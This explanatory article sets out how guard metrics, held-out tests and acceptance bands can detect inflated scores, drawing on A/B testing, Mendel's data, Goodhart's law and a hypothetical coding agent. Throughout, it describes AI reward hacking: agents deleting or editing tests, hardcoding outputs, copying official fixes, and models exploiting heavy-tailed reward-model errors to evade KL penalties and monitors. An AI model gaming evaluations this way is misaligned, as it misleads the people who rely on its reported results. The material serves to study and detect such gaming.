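# Detecting Gamed Evaluation Metrics with Guard Metrics and Two-Sided Thresholds

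## What guard metrics and two-sided thresholds are

Guard metrics and two-sided thresholds are checks on whether an improvement in a score is real. Scores usually stand in for something harder to measure: exam marks for learning, waiting times for the quality of a hospital, benchmark results for the ability of an AI system. A score can therefore improve without any improvement in what it stands for. A guard metric is a second measurement, not itself the goal, that helps show whether the improvement is real. A two-sided threshold flags a result for review if it is either too poor or implausibly good. Product teams, statisticians, factory inspectors and AI evaluators use versions of these checks, mostly under other names.

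### A coding agent that improves very fast

Suppose a company is developing a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. Each month the company gives the agent 100 bugs to fix, and an automatic scorer runs tests on each fix. A bug counts as solved if every test passes. Last month's version solved 40 of the 100 bugs, and this month's solves 90. The increase has four possible explanations: real progress, luck, a broken measurement and gaming.

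On 100 bugs, chance typically moves a 40% pass rate by about five percentage points, so luck cannot account for a jump of 50 points. On ten bugs it might, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least as large as four passes against nine, in favour of the new one, two or three times in a hundred. It would happen more often if the company tried twenty versions and reported the best. Small samples have probably misled published research in this way. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which rounded buttons had apparently raised clicks by 55% over 919 visits. In three new tests, each with at least 1.9 million users, the estimated gain was below 1%.

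A measurement could be broken simply because the scorer records a pass whenever it crashes before the tests finish. Kohavi and colleagues describe a real case at the Wikimedia Foundation. Staff doubted a 15% drop because it was so large, and an outside statistician found signs of a bug in how the software assigned or recorded visitors.

Gaming means raising a score without improving the ability or quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended this. A coding agent might delete a failing test, or write code that returns the right answer only for the inputs in the tests. Exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored is usually called reward hacking when an AI system does it, and researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, have seen it in their own tests. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) mentions an older example from a reimplementation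 of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in which the computer player learned to pass forever if the rules allowed passing.

In this example, the pass rate is the target metric, the score that the company optimises and reports. For a guard metric, the company could write a second set of tests for the same bugs and hide these held-out tests from both the agent and the engineers who tune it. If the 90 fixes are real, most of them will pass the held-out tests too, but if the agent has tailored its code to the visible tests, the held-out pass rate will stay near 40%.

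Other guard metrics should hold steady instead of rising. The company could count how many of the program's existing features still work after each fix, since a fall would mean the agent had repaired one thing by breaking another. It could also track the share of runs flagged by a transcript monitor, a language model that reads the record of a run (the commands, the edited files) and reports suspected gaming.

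The ceiling is the highest score that honest work could reach. Suppose six of the 100 bugs have faulty tests that reject a correct fix. An honest agent can then score at most 94%, so a score of 97% would prove, without any statistics, that something was wrong. A score of 90% is below the ceiling, so it doesn't prove anything by itself.

A two-sided threshold, also called an acceptance band, is the range of results that a company accepts without further inquiry. If the pass rate is now 40% and past monthly updates moved it by no more than 15 points, the company might set the band from 25% to 55%. A score of 20% would then trigger a review, though most teams would investigate such a disappointing result anyway. The upper limit matters because few people look for errors in a result they like. With that limit in place, a score of 90% also goes to review.

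A result flagged for review as possibly gamed may be honest, in which case it is a false positive. The proportion of flagged results that are false positives depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all results that are gamed.

A patient survey served as a guard metric for an English hospital target. In the 2000s the health service pressed emergency departments to see patients within four hours. According to Thomas and Uminsky, who draw on a case study by Bevan and Hood, official figures showed 90% of patients seen in time, but only 69% of patients reported this in a survey. Some hospitals had cancelled operations to move staff into the emergency room, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. The 21-point gap was a reason to investigate, but the survey alone could not have shown how much of it came from such practices, since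 patients may misremember a wait or measure it from a different starting point.

The same case study includes a saying about Soviet factories, that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%". Anyone who can control the size of a gain can keep it inside the acceptance band, and then only a guard metric has a chance of exposing it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general reason to expect gaming. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a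 good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and Thomas and Uminsky both summarise:

- Regressional: the score and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for whatever else raises it, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: hard optimisation pushes results outside the range in which the score and the goal used to move together.
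- Causal: the score and the goal go together without the score causing the goal, so that raising the score directly may leave the goal unmoved.
- Adversarial: someone, or some system, deliberately manipulates the score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a possible example of the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. If it does, the system in training produces longer answers that are no better, even if nobody intended this.

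The acceptance band is most useful against extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional error as the easiest to beat, because an evaluator can estimate how much of a high score is noise and discount it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour, but an upper limit based on past results at least marks where scores go beyond the range seen before.

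In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimising the score doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. As the score rises, a guard metric that tracks the goal well would stay flat under the weak form and fall under the strong form.

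### Where the two checks come from

The clearest precursor of the guard metric comes from online experiments, or A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* uses "guardrail metric" for a measurement that experimenters monitor to catch unintended harm from a change that improves the main measure. Typical choices are crash rates, loading times and the number of people who contact customer support. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends computing a core set of such metrics for every experiment on a product, so that a team cannot leave out an inconvenient one.

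These metrics began more as protection against side effects than against cheating, but the two overlap. Spotify gives the example of a design that raises conversions by annoying users into clicking, which is gaming in the sense used here. Spotify also says it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect harm. According to the same page, that figure includes experiments whose main measure showed no improvement, so it is hard to read as a detection rate.

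An older form of this suspicion of good news is Twyman's law, which holds that a figure that looks interesting is usually wrong. *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020) credits it to William Anthony Twyman, a British specialist in measuring radio and television audiences, who apparently never wrote it down. Ehrenberg (1977), one of his co-authors, gives an early printed version in *Rudiments of Numeracy* as "any reading which looks interesting or different is probably wrong". Ehrenberg was arguing for clear tables, on the grounds that people must notice an unusual reading before they can apply the law.

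Twyman's law is a rule of thumb, and estimates of how often it holds are rough. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, recalls invoking it many times at Microsoft and Airbnb and finding an invalidating fault in "probably 9 out of 10" cases. This figure is one expert's memory of results he already considered suspicious. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives firmer practical advice, which is to accept a highly unusual result only on much stronger statistical evidence than an ordinary one.

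Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, which founded genetics, produced data that were too good in a different way. Mendel predicted that certain traits would appear in fixed ratios such as three to one. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher asked how closely Mendel's counts should have matched those ratios. He used the chi-square statistic, which divides the squared gap between each observed and expected count by the expected count, then adds up the results. If the theory is true and only chance causes deviations, the total should average the number of independent comparisons, which was 84. Mendel's total was 41.6. Chance would produce a fit this close about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010) simulated the experiments a million times in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* and estimated the probability at 2 in 100,000.

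Fisher's second argument depends on a mistake in Mendel's expectation. To test whether a plant was purebred for a dominant trait, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and called the parent purebred if all ten showed the trait. But each offspring of a hybrid has a 75% chance of showing the trait, so a hybrid has a 0.75^10, or 5.6%, chance of passing the test. Among 600 plants, Mendel should therefore have counted about 222 as purebred, but he reported 201, close to the 200 he mistakenly expected. Fisher calculated that a deviation this far toward Mendel's expectation would occur once in 29 trials. He found the same pattern in another of the experiments, and calculated that a total deviation as large as that of the two together would occur only once in 444 trials.

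None of this shows who was responsible. Fisher considered an innocent cause, the temptation to give the theory the benefit of the doubt when sorting misshapen or discoloured seeds, but thought it could not explain the results where Mendel had classified whole plants. He also raised the possibility of an assistant "who knew too well what was expected". Pires and Branco offer a model in which unconscious bias explains the pattern without deliberate fraud. The statistical finding has held up better than any explanation of it. *Mendel's pea crosses* reports that a later reassessment essentially upheld Fisher's criticism, while the review *Mendel* describes leading pea geneticists on opposite sides of the dispute.

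Two-sided checks became routine in factories through the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. An inspector plots the number of defects in each batch and draws limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the long-run average. If the average is 16 defects and the variation is purely random, the standard deviation is 4, so the limits are 4 and 28. A batch with 30 defects suggests that the production process has gone wrong. A batch with one defect may mean that the process has improved, or that a gauge has jammed or the inspector has stopped checking.

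A two-sided threshold can't flag suspiciously good results when normal results are already close to perfect. With an average of 4 defects, the lower limit would be minus 2, and even a batch with no defects would not cross it. Likewise, once the coding agent routinely solves 95 bugs in 100, even a perfect score would not look suspicious, so the company has to rely on guard metrics or harder tasks.

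### Gaming, contamination and honest error

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, when developers collect web pages in bulk and some contain the test. The agent then submits a correct fix and the scorer rightly passes it, but the agent has recalled the answer and might fail on a bug it had never seen. A developer who adds the test questions on purpose is using contamination to game the score.

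An honest error is a mistake in the scoring, data or analysis that nobody has exploited. A guard metric can miss it if the same mistake affects both sides of a comparison. Microsoft describes an experiment in which a configuration fault removed the search box from both versions of a news page, so the harm appeared only in a comparison with users outside the experiment.

An acceptance band uses only the size of a result, so different causes can trigger the same alarm. Gaming, contamination, honest error, luck on a small test and real progress can each raise the agent's score from 40% to 90%. Further checks can separate most of these causes. The table gives the pass rate the company should expect in simple cases, where a single cause explains the whole jump.

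| Cause of the jump | Same bugs, run again | New bugs, same scorer | Same fixes, separate held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real progress | near 90% | near 90% | near 90% |
| Luck | back towards 40% | back towards 40% | near 90% |
| Contamination | near 90% | back towards 40% | near 90% |
| Broken scorer | near 90% | near 90% | near 40% |
| Gaming of the visible tests | near 90% | near 90% | near 40% |

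A broken scorer and a gamed one produce the same values in every column, so to tell them apart someone has to read the scorer's code and the record of what the agent did.

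## What an unexpectedly large gain tells you

A large gain is evidence of gaming only if gamed results show large gains more often than honest ones do. The probability that a result with a large gain was gamed depends on how common gaming is and on how much honest and gamed gains vary. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, calculates it from these quantities.

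Let b be the base rate. Let g(x) be the density of gamed results at a gain of x, which is roughly how often a gamed result gains that much, and let h(x) be the same density for honest results. Then:

P(gamed, given a gain of x) = b × g(x) / [b × g(x) + (1 − b) × h(x)]

The numerator is the share of all results that are gamed and gain x. The denominator is the share of all results that gain x, gamed or honest. Honest results here include lucky ones and those inflated by a scoring error that no one exploited.

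### A worked example

Suppose the company with the coding agent replaces its 100 bugs with several thousand, so that chance moves the pass rate by only a point or so. In this example, which uses invented figures, 5% of the results the company sees are gamed. Honest gains follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2. Gamed gains follow a wider one, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6.

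If a new version gains 3 points, the probability density at that gain is 0.176 for honest work and 0.034 for gaming. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 95% and 5% gives 0.167 and 0.0017, so the chance of gaming is about 1%. The company should be less suspicious than before the result, because a gain of 3 points is typical of honest work.

For a gain of 8 points, the honest density drops to 0.0022 and the gamed density rises to 0.063. The same multiplication gives 0.0021 and 0.0031, so the chance of gaming is about 60%.

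The chance that a large gain was gamed depends heavily on the base rate of gaming, which few organisations know. A gain of 8 would put that chance at 22% if 1% of results were gamed, and at 88% if 20% were.

The chance of gaming is even more sensitive to the upper end of the honest curve. Between 8 and 10 points, the honest density falls by a factor of 33 while the gamed density barely changes, which raises the chance of gaming from 60% to 98%. That steep fall comes from the shape of the normal curve, and the company could hardly check it against its own records, because the curve puts only one or two of every 1,000 honest results above 8 points.

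### When honest breakthroughs happen

Now suppose that 10% of honest results are breakthroughs, such as a new training method that works, and that their gains follow the same distribution as gamed gains. The gains from the other 90% are distributed as before.

| Gain in points | Chance of gaming, no breakthroughs | Chance of gaming, 10% of honest results are breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1% |
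| 6 | 9% | 9% |
| 8 | 60% | 29% |
| 10 | 98% | 34% |
| 12 | above 99.9% | 34% |

In the right-hand column, the chance of gaming stops rising at just over 34%. Ordinary honest results almost never produce very large gains, so nearly all results at that level are either gamed (5% of the total) or breakthroughs (10% of the remaining 95%, or 9.5%). Gains in these two groups follow the same distribution, so an even larger gain doesn't help distinguish them, and the chance of gaming levels off at 5 / (5 + 9.5), or 34.5%.

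The size of a gain alone can therefore make gaming the more likely explanation only where honest breakthroughs are rarer than gaming. If breakthroughs made up 1% of honest results instead of 10%, the limit would be 84%. A company that has never seen an honest jump of 10 points has good reason to doubt one, but a laboratory in a field where such jumps happen every year has much less reason. Many AI evaluators are in the laboratory's position because real progress on AI benchmarks is rapid.

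The calculation assumes that breakthroughs can be as large as gamed gains. That assumption fails above some ceiling, where size alone is again enough to identify gaming. Below the ceiling, the company needs other evidence, such as a held-out test. If the test fails to confirm 90% of gamed gains and 10% of honest ones, a failure multiplies the odds of gaming by nine, which would raise a 34% chance to about 83%.

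### Luck as the rival explanation

On a small test, luck is often a better explanation of a large gain than either gaming or a breakthrough. Kohavi and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate how often it is the right one in A/B tests. They calculate the false positive risk, which is the chance that a statistically significant improvement came from a change with no real effect. (A false positive in this sense is luck mistaken for an effect, not an honest result flagged as gamed.) For improvements, the formula is:

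false positive risk = a × π / [a × π + power × (1 − π)]

Here π is the share of changes that have no real effect, and a is the chance that such a change shows a significant improvement anyway, which is 2.5% under the usual rule. Power is the chance that the test detects a real improvement of the expected size.

If 100 of 1,000 changes really work, which is about the success rate that Kohavi and colleagues list for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, tests with 80% power detect 80 of them. The tests also pass 22 or 23 of the 900 changes that do nothing, so the false positive risk is 22%. If small samples cut the power to 20%, the tests detect only 20 real improvements and the risk rises to 53%.

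Kohavi and colleagues give the example of a published test with a reported improvement of 337%. Three of 82 visitors to the old web page took the action the site wanted, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one. The article reported a p-value of 0.009, meaning that if the new page had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than once in a hundred tests. Kohavi and colleagues put the test's power to detect a 10% improvement at about 3%. Even if a third of such changes worked, the highest success rate on their list, the false positive risk would be 63%.

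That 63% assumes that real improvements are around 10%. If an effect really were 337%, Kohavi and colleagues' own rule for sample sizes would require only about 37 visitors per page to detect it. So the dispute is again about how common very large genuine effects are. They base their view on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft, in which they never saw conversions improve by anywhere near that much.

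Luck also makes real effects look larger than they are. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is a harmless 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, because only estimates well above the true effect are then large enough to be significant.

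Their main example is a study of 2,972 people, which found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for the rest. The 8-point difference was significant, but its standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of at least about 6.5 points could have been significant. Earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found effects of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would overstate it eightfold on average. The overstatement would be 25-fold at 0.3 points and 77-fold at 0.1 points. At 0.1 points, a significant result would also have a 46% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

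The same thing can happen to the coding agent. On the original test of 100 bugs, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain must be at least roughly 14 points to be significant. If an update's true improvement were 2 points, any significant gain would overstate it about sevenfold or more, even though nobody had gamed the test.

These calculations need a believable figure for the true effect from outside the study. There is also some doubt about whether to use them routinely. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use them himself because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly the original article recommends them. The disagreement is about how researchers should report and plan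 studies, not about the arithmetic that makes significant results from weak tests too large.

A gain can also be too large for luck to explain. Kohavi examined a published test in which new wording on a button raised clicks by 75%, from 0.91% to 1.59% of visitors. He estimated that the test had 7.3% power to detect a true improvement of 5%, and that such an improvement would appear as 23% on average in tests that reached significance. He suspected that luck explained the result. But with about 22,000 visitors per version, those click rates put the difference more than six standard errors from zero, which doesn't fit the p-value of 0.02 he quotes. If the published counts are right, luck could make a true 5% improvement appear as 23% but almost never as 75%, so a broken measurement or a real effect becomes more likely.

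### Choosing the best of many attempts

When a company tests many versions and reports the best one, luck is more likely to have inflated the result. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will disappoint on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

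The problem shrinks when one option is clearly better, because the best option is then chosen more often. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects a simulation error and raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one unit apart. At that spacing, the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

The more versions of its agent the company tests, the higher its best score is likely to be by chance alone. If it tests twenty equally good versions on 100 bugs, and each would solve 40% in the long run, the best will score about 49% on average. An upper limit suited to a single attempt would be too low for the best of twenty, so an evaluator has to know how many versions the company tried.

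Picking the highest scorer may still be the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the error lies in treating the winner's score as a forecast of its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates identifying the best option from estimating how good it is, and finds that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants. A team that has tested every version equally thoroughly can use the raw ranking to choose one, but any team that publishes the winner's score has to correct it first.

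The simplest correction is to run the winner again on new tasks, because using the same data to choose the winner and to measure it inflates its score. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) therefore relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training data and does worse on other data.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: pull each estimate towards what past experience suggests. If true gains have mean m and variance τ², and the test adds normal noise with variance σ², the best estimate after observing a gain of x is:

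m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − m)

Suppose true gains average 2 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the test of 100 bugs adds noise with a standard deviation of 7. If the observed gain is 20 points, the formula estimates a true gain of about 3.4. It attributes most of even a very large gain to noise because it assumes that true gains are normally distributed, so true gains that large almost never occur.

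Larger samples reduce noise, but not gaming or any other bias. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) adds a bias term to the false positive risk and finds that larger samples do not eliminate this risk in heavily biased studies. For example, a coding agent that edits the tests when evaluated on 100 bugs will be just as likely to edit them when evaluated on 10,000.

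### Light tails and heavy tails

The meaning of an extreme result depends on which of its possible causes produces extremes most often. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly probability falls as values get larger. A normal distribution has light tails because values far from the average are very rare. Heavy-tailed quantities, such as financial returns, occasionally produce a value much larger than the rest.

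*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a score U that is the sum of true quality V and an error X. It analyzes how the average true quality of results scoring above a threshold t changes as t goes to infinity. An evaluator who reviews everything above an upper limit is in a similar situation.

If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the results above the threshold falls back to that of all results. A very high score then carries no information about quality, because extreme values are much more likely for the error than for quality. Suppose quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the error exceeds any large value x with probability 1/x³. Quality exceeds 10 about once in 10^23 cases and the error once in 1,000, so a score far above 10 is almost certainly due to the error.

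If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of results above the threshold grows indefinitely as the threshold rises. The best work is then found among the high scores, even though each score contains some error. An upper limit on scores would catch mostly excellent results in this case, but mostly worthless ones if the error were heavy-tailed.

Both results assume that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. They give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but large errors occur only in work of middling quality. The highest scores then come from middling work with large errors, so average quality no longer rises indefinitely with the score. Gaming could easily produce this pattern, since an agent that can't fix a bug has more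 reason to tamper with the test than one that can.

The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. To stop the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, developers usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

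A model can raise its average score by occasionally producing greatly overrated answers. Suppose it produces an answer overrated by 1,000 points once in every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 1. If the original model produced answers overrated by that much with probability 1/1,000³, the KL divergence is only about 0.014. If errors had an exponential tail, which is light, the original probability would be so small that the divergence would be almost 1. A model facing heavy-tailed errors can therefore push the penalty towards zero and keep the higher average score by making the overrated answers rarer and more extreme, even though its answers are on the whole no better than at the start.

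Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous, and the search produced only modest increases. But it covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so they could not rule out rare extreme errors. Light tails also don't explain why other researchers have measured reward over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it results from dependence between error and quality.

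Heavy tails in the true effects have the opposite implication. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) considers experiments whose true effects have heavier tails than the normally distributed noise. In that case, an estimate very far from the average most likely reflects a true effect that is also very far from it, so the Bayesian correction should shrink an extreme gain much less than the formula above does. To interpret a jump of 50 points, a company has to judge whether real progress, luck or gaming has the heaviest tail in its own setting, and it will usually have seen too few extreme results to be sure.

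All of this applies best to measures without an upper bound, such as revenue or program speed. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, though gaming can still be the most common cause of scores near the top.

### Evidence too unanimous to believe

Results can also be suspicious because they agree with each other too well, as with Mendel's peas. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a Bayesian model that allows for a rare, hidden fault that makes a test give the same answer whatever the truth.

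In the paper's simplest example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which they consider equally likely. A chemical test for British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so they repeat it. But 1% of pots from each place contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time. After five positive results in a row, the probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95%. After twenty, it has fallen to 62%, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have produced a few negatives by then, whereas a pot with the additive often would not. The probability that the pot contains the additive has risen from 1% to about 75%.

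The model gives a similar result for police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues use error rates from an experiment in which witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time, and estimate that a witness would pick an innocent suspect by chance about 13% of the time. They assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to 59% after ten. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

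Gunn and colleagues also apply the model to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had voted to convict. With 23 judges and plausible error rates, requiring at least one dissent substantially reduces the risk of a false conviction. They admit that the judges discussed cases with each other, so the votes were not independent, although the model assumes they were.

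Their general conclusion supports the acceptance band. If a rare fault can produce consistent results, a decision rule that accepts anything above some level of agreement also needs an upper limit. For the coding agent, suppose an honest version solves 80% of bugs and one scorer in 1,000 has a fault that makes it pass everything. The chance that the scorer is faulty is about 8% after 20 passes out of 20, and 88% after 40 out of 40.

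The strength of this effect depends on what the fault does. If 80% of the pots with the additive came from Britain, an endless run of positive results would push the probability of British origin towards 80%, not 50%. If the test still worked slightly on those pots, the probability would fall at first and then rise towards 100%. The calculation also depends on honest results being imperfect. An agent that solves 99.9% of bugs would pass 40 out of 40 almost every time, so a perfect run would be very little evidence about the scorer.

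### The case against suspecting success

Reviewing large gains can burden mainly the people who do the best work. Suppose the company in the worked example reviews every gain above 8 points. Of 1,000 results, 50 are gamed, and about 32 of those exceed the limit. If there are no breakthroughs, only one or two honest results also exceed it, so nearly every review finds gaming. But if 95 of the honest results are breakthroughs, 60 of them go to review too. Two-thirds of the flagged results are then false positives, and almost all of those are breakthroughs, the company's most valuable work.

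If a flag counts as an accusation, or a review takes months, engineers have a reason to avoid ambitious projects. Gunn and colleagues note that a casino that always threw out gamblers on a winning streak would soon have no customers, even though a long streak is some evidence of cheating.

People who know the upper limit can also aim below it, like the Soviet factory director who never exceeded his plan by too much. If everyone behind the 32 gamed results scaled them back to between 7 and 8 points, the company might notice the cluster, since about three-quarters of the results in that range would be gamed. The gamed results would be harder to notice at 3 to 4 points, where honest results are common and only about one result in five would be gamed. The limit would still have cut those false gains from more than 8 points to 3 or 4, but the company could no longer use it to identify who was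 gaming.

Honest people may do the same to avoid trouble. A team with a real improvement of 12 points could release half of it now and half next month, which delays the benefit and distorts the records the company uses to set its next acceptance band. Kwa and colleagues describe a related problem in AI training. If developers cap a stock-trading agent's reward to prevent extreme values, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, though these may matter most.

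These objections are much stronger against penalising large gains than against checking them. Kohavi and colleagues recommend repeating surprising experiments, and Kohavi says the most extreme results he uses in his teaching have been replicated several times. A quick repeat takes little effort and gives an honest team stronger evidence for its claim. But it can only rule out luck, so the company also needs a guard metric to detect gaming. Where breakthroughs outnumber gamed results, reviewers should expect most of the large gains they examine to be real.

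## How to set a guard metric and an acceptance band

A good guard metric stays steady or rises when there is real improvement, worsens under the likely exploits, and cannot easily be moved by the optimiser (the person or system trying to raise the target metric). An acceptance band needs limits that honest results rarely cross and a plan for what to do when a result crosses one.

### Choosing a guard metric

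The company with the coding agent can start by listing the ways its agent might cheat and what each would change. Held-out tests expose code tailored to the visible tests, and a test count exposes deleted tests. But if the agent copies the official fix from the project's version history, the code works and neither check will catch it, so the company needs another guard, such as a transcript monitor.

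A guard should also rarely fall when the work is honest. Suppose one guard falls in 90% of gamed results and 30% of honest ones, while another falls in 60% of gamed results and only 5% of honest ones. A fall in the second guard is stronger evidence of gaming, because it multiplies the odds of gaming by 12, compared with 3 for the first. But the first guard is better for ruling out gaming. When it does not fall, the odds of gaming shrink by a factor of 7, compared with about 2.4 for the second.

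Most guards measure side costs, performance on held-out tests, effort, or the integrity of the evaluation itself.

Spotify notes that harmful side effects can include lower revenue and less use of other parts of the product. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) give the example of a change meant to increase music listening, with podcast listening as the guard metric because users might switch from one to the other. Honest improvements can have such side effects too, so a fall in this kind of guard metric shows that the gain came with a loss elsewhere, but not that anyone gamed the score.

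Held-out tests can be very effective at detecting hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found almost no hacks that passed every held-out test on clearly specified problems. However, its researchers reviewed by hand only the solutions that an automated check had flagged, so they may have missed some hacks. Some hacks failed even the visible tests, so a company that inspects only passing solutions will undercount attempts. On vaguely specified problems, an honest solution can fail a held-out test that depends on a requirement missing from the task description.

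Measures of effort assume that cheating is usually easier than doing the work. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It cuts the reasoning off at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the reward. A model that solves the problem honestly usually needs most of its reasoning to get the answer right, while a model that has found a leaked answer can score well almost at once. The measure is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept, which is 0.2 if the reward jumps from 0 to 1 after 80% of the reasoning and 0.9 if it jumps after 10%. In mathematics, this measure detected hacking over 65% better than the strongest monitor that read the reasoning. It would probably also flag honest answers to very easy questions, which need little reasoning.

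Integrity checks test whether the evaluation worked as intended, whatever the score. In online experiments, Schultzberg and colleagues include a test of whether the software split users between the two versions in the planned proportions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each of the model's code fixes in a separate environment, so that changes to the model's workspace could not affect the scorer. It also describes removing later version history that could reveal the official fix, and using a second model to examine passing solutions for signs of hacking.

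### Two decision rules

Once a company has chosen a guard metric, it has to decide how much evidence of harm should block a result. It can reject a result if the data show harm, or it can accept a result only if the data rule out a fall in the guard metric beyond a margin, which is the largest fall the company will tolerate.

Let d be the measured change in a guard for which higher is better, s its standard error, and m the margin. With the usual 5% error rate, the rules are:

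reject if d + 1.645 × s < 0

accept only if d − 1.645 × s > −m

Statisticians call these an inferiority test and a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) formally states the non-inferiority test for two predictive models tested on the same data. The test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least the margin, and rejects it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it.

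The table applies both rules to four possible results, with a margin of 3 points. The interval runs from d − 1.645 × s to d + 1.645 × s.

| Interval for the change in the guard | Reject if harm is shown | Accept only if a fall of 3 points or more is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | accept | accept |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | reject | accept |
| −9 to +3 | accept | do not accept |
| −12 to −4 | reject | do not accept |

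In the second row, the harm is almost certainly real but small. In the third, the test was too small to show much, and one rule treats that uncertainty as a pass while the other treats it as a failure.

Statistical power determines how often this happens. The chance that the first rule detects a true fall of m, and the chance that the second rule accepts a change with no effect at all, are both:

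Φ(m / s − 1.645)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Suppose the company uses 100 questions as a guard, and on 10 of them only one of the two versions of its agent, old or new, is right. The standard error of the change is then about 3.2 points. With a margin of 3 points, the formula gives 24%, so the first rule would miss a true 3-point fall about three times in four, and the second would block a harmless update equally often. Raising the 24% to 80% would take about 690 questions.

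*Stateful CARS* (2026) tested six configurations of an agent on the same 15 tasks with a margin of 0.10. Four failed the second rule only because their intervals were too wide. The paper treats this as a lack of data, not as evidence of harm. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 542 tasks to check whether compressed coding models stayed within 3 points of the top version. One model size passed clearly, but two others narrowly missed the 0.05 cut-off, with p-values of 0.051.

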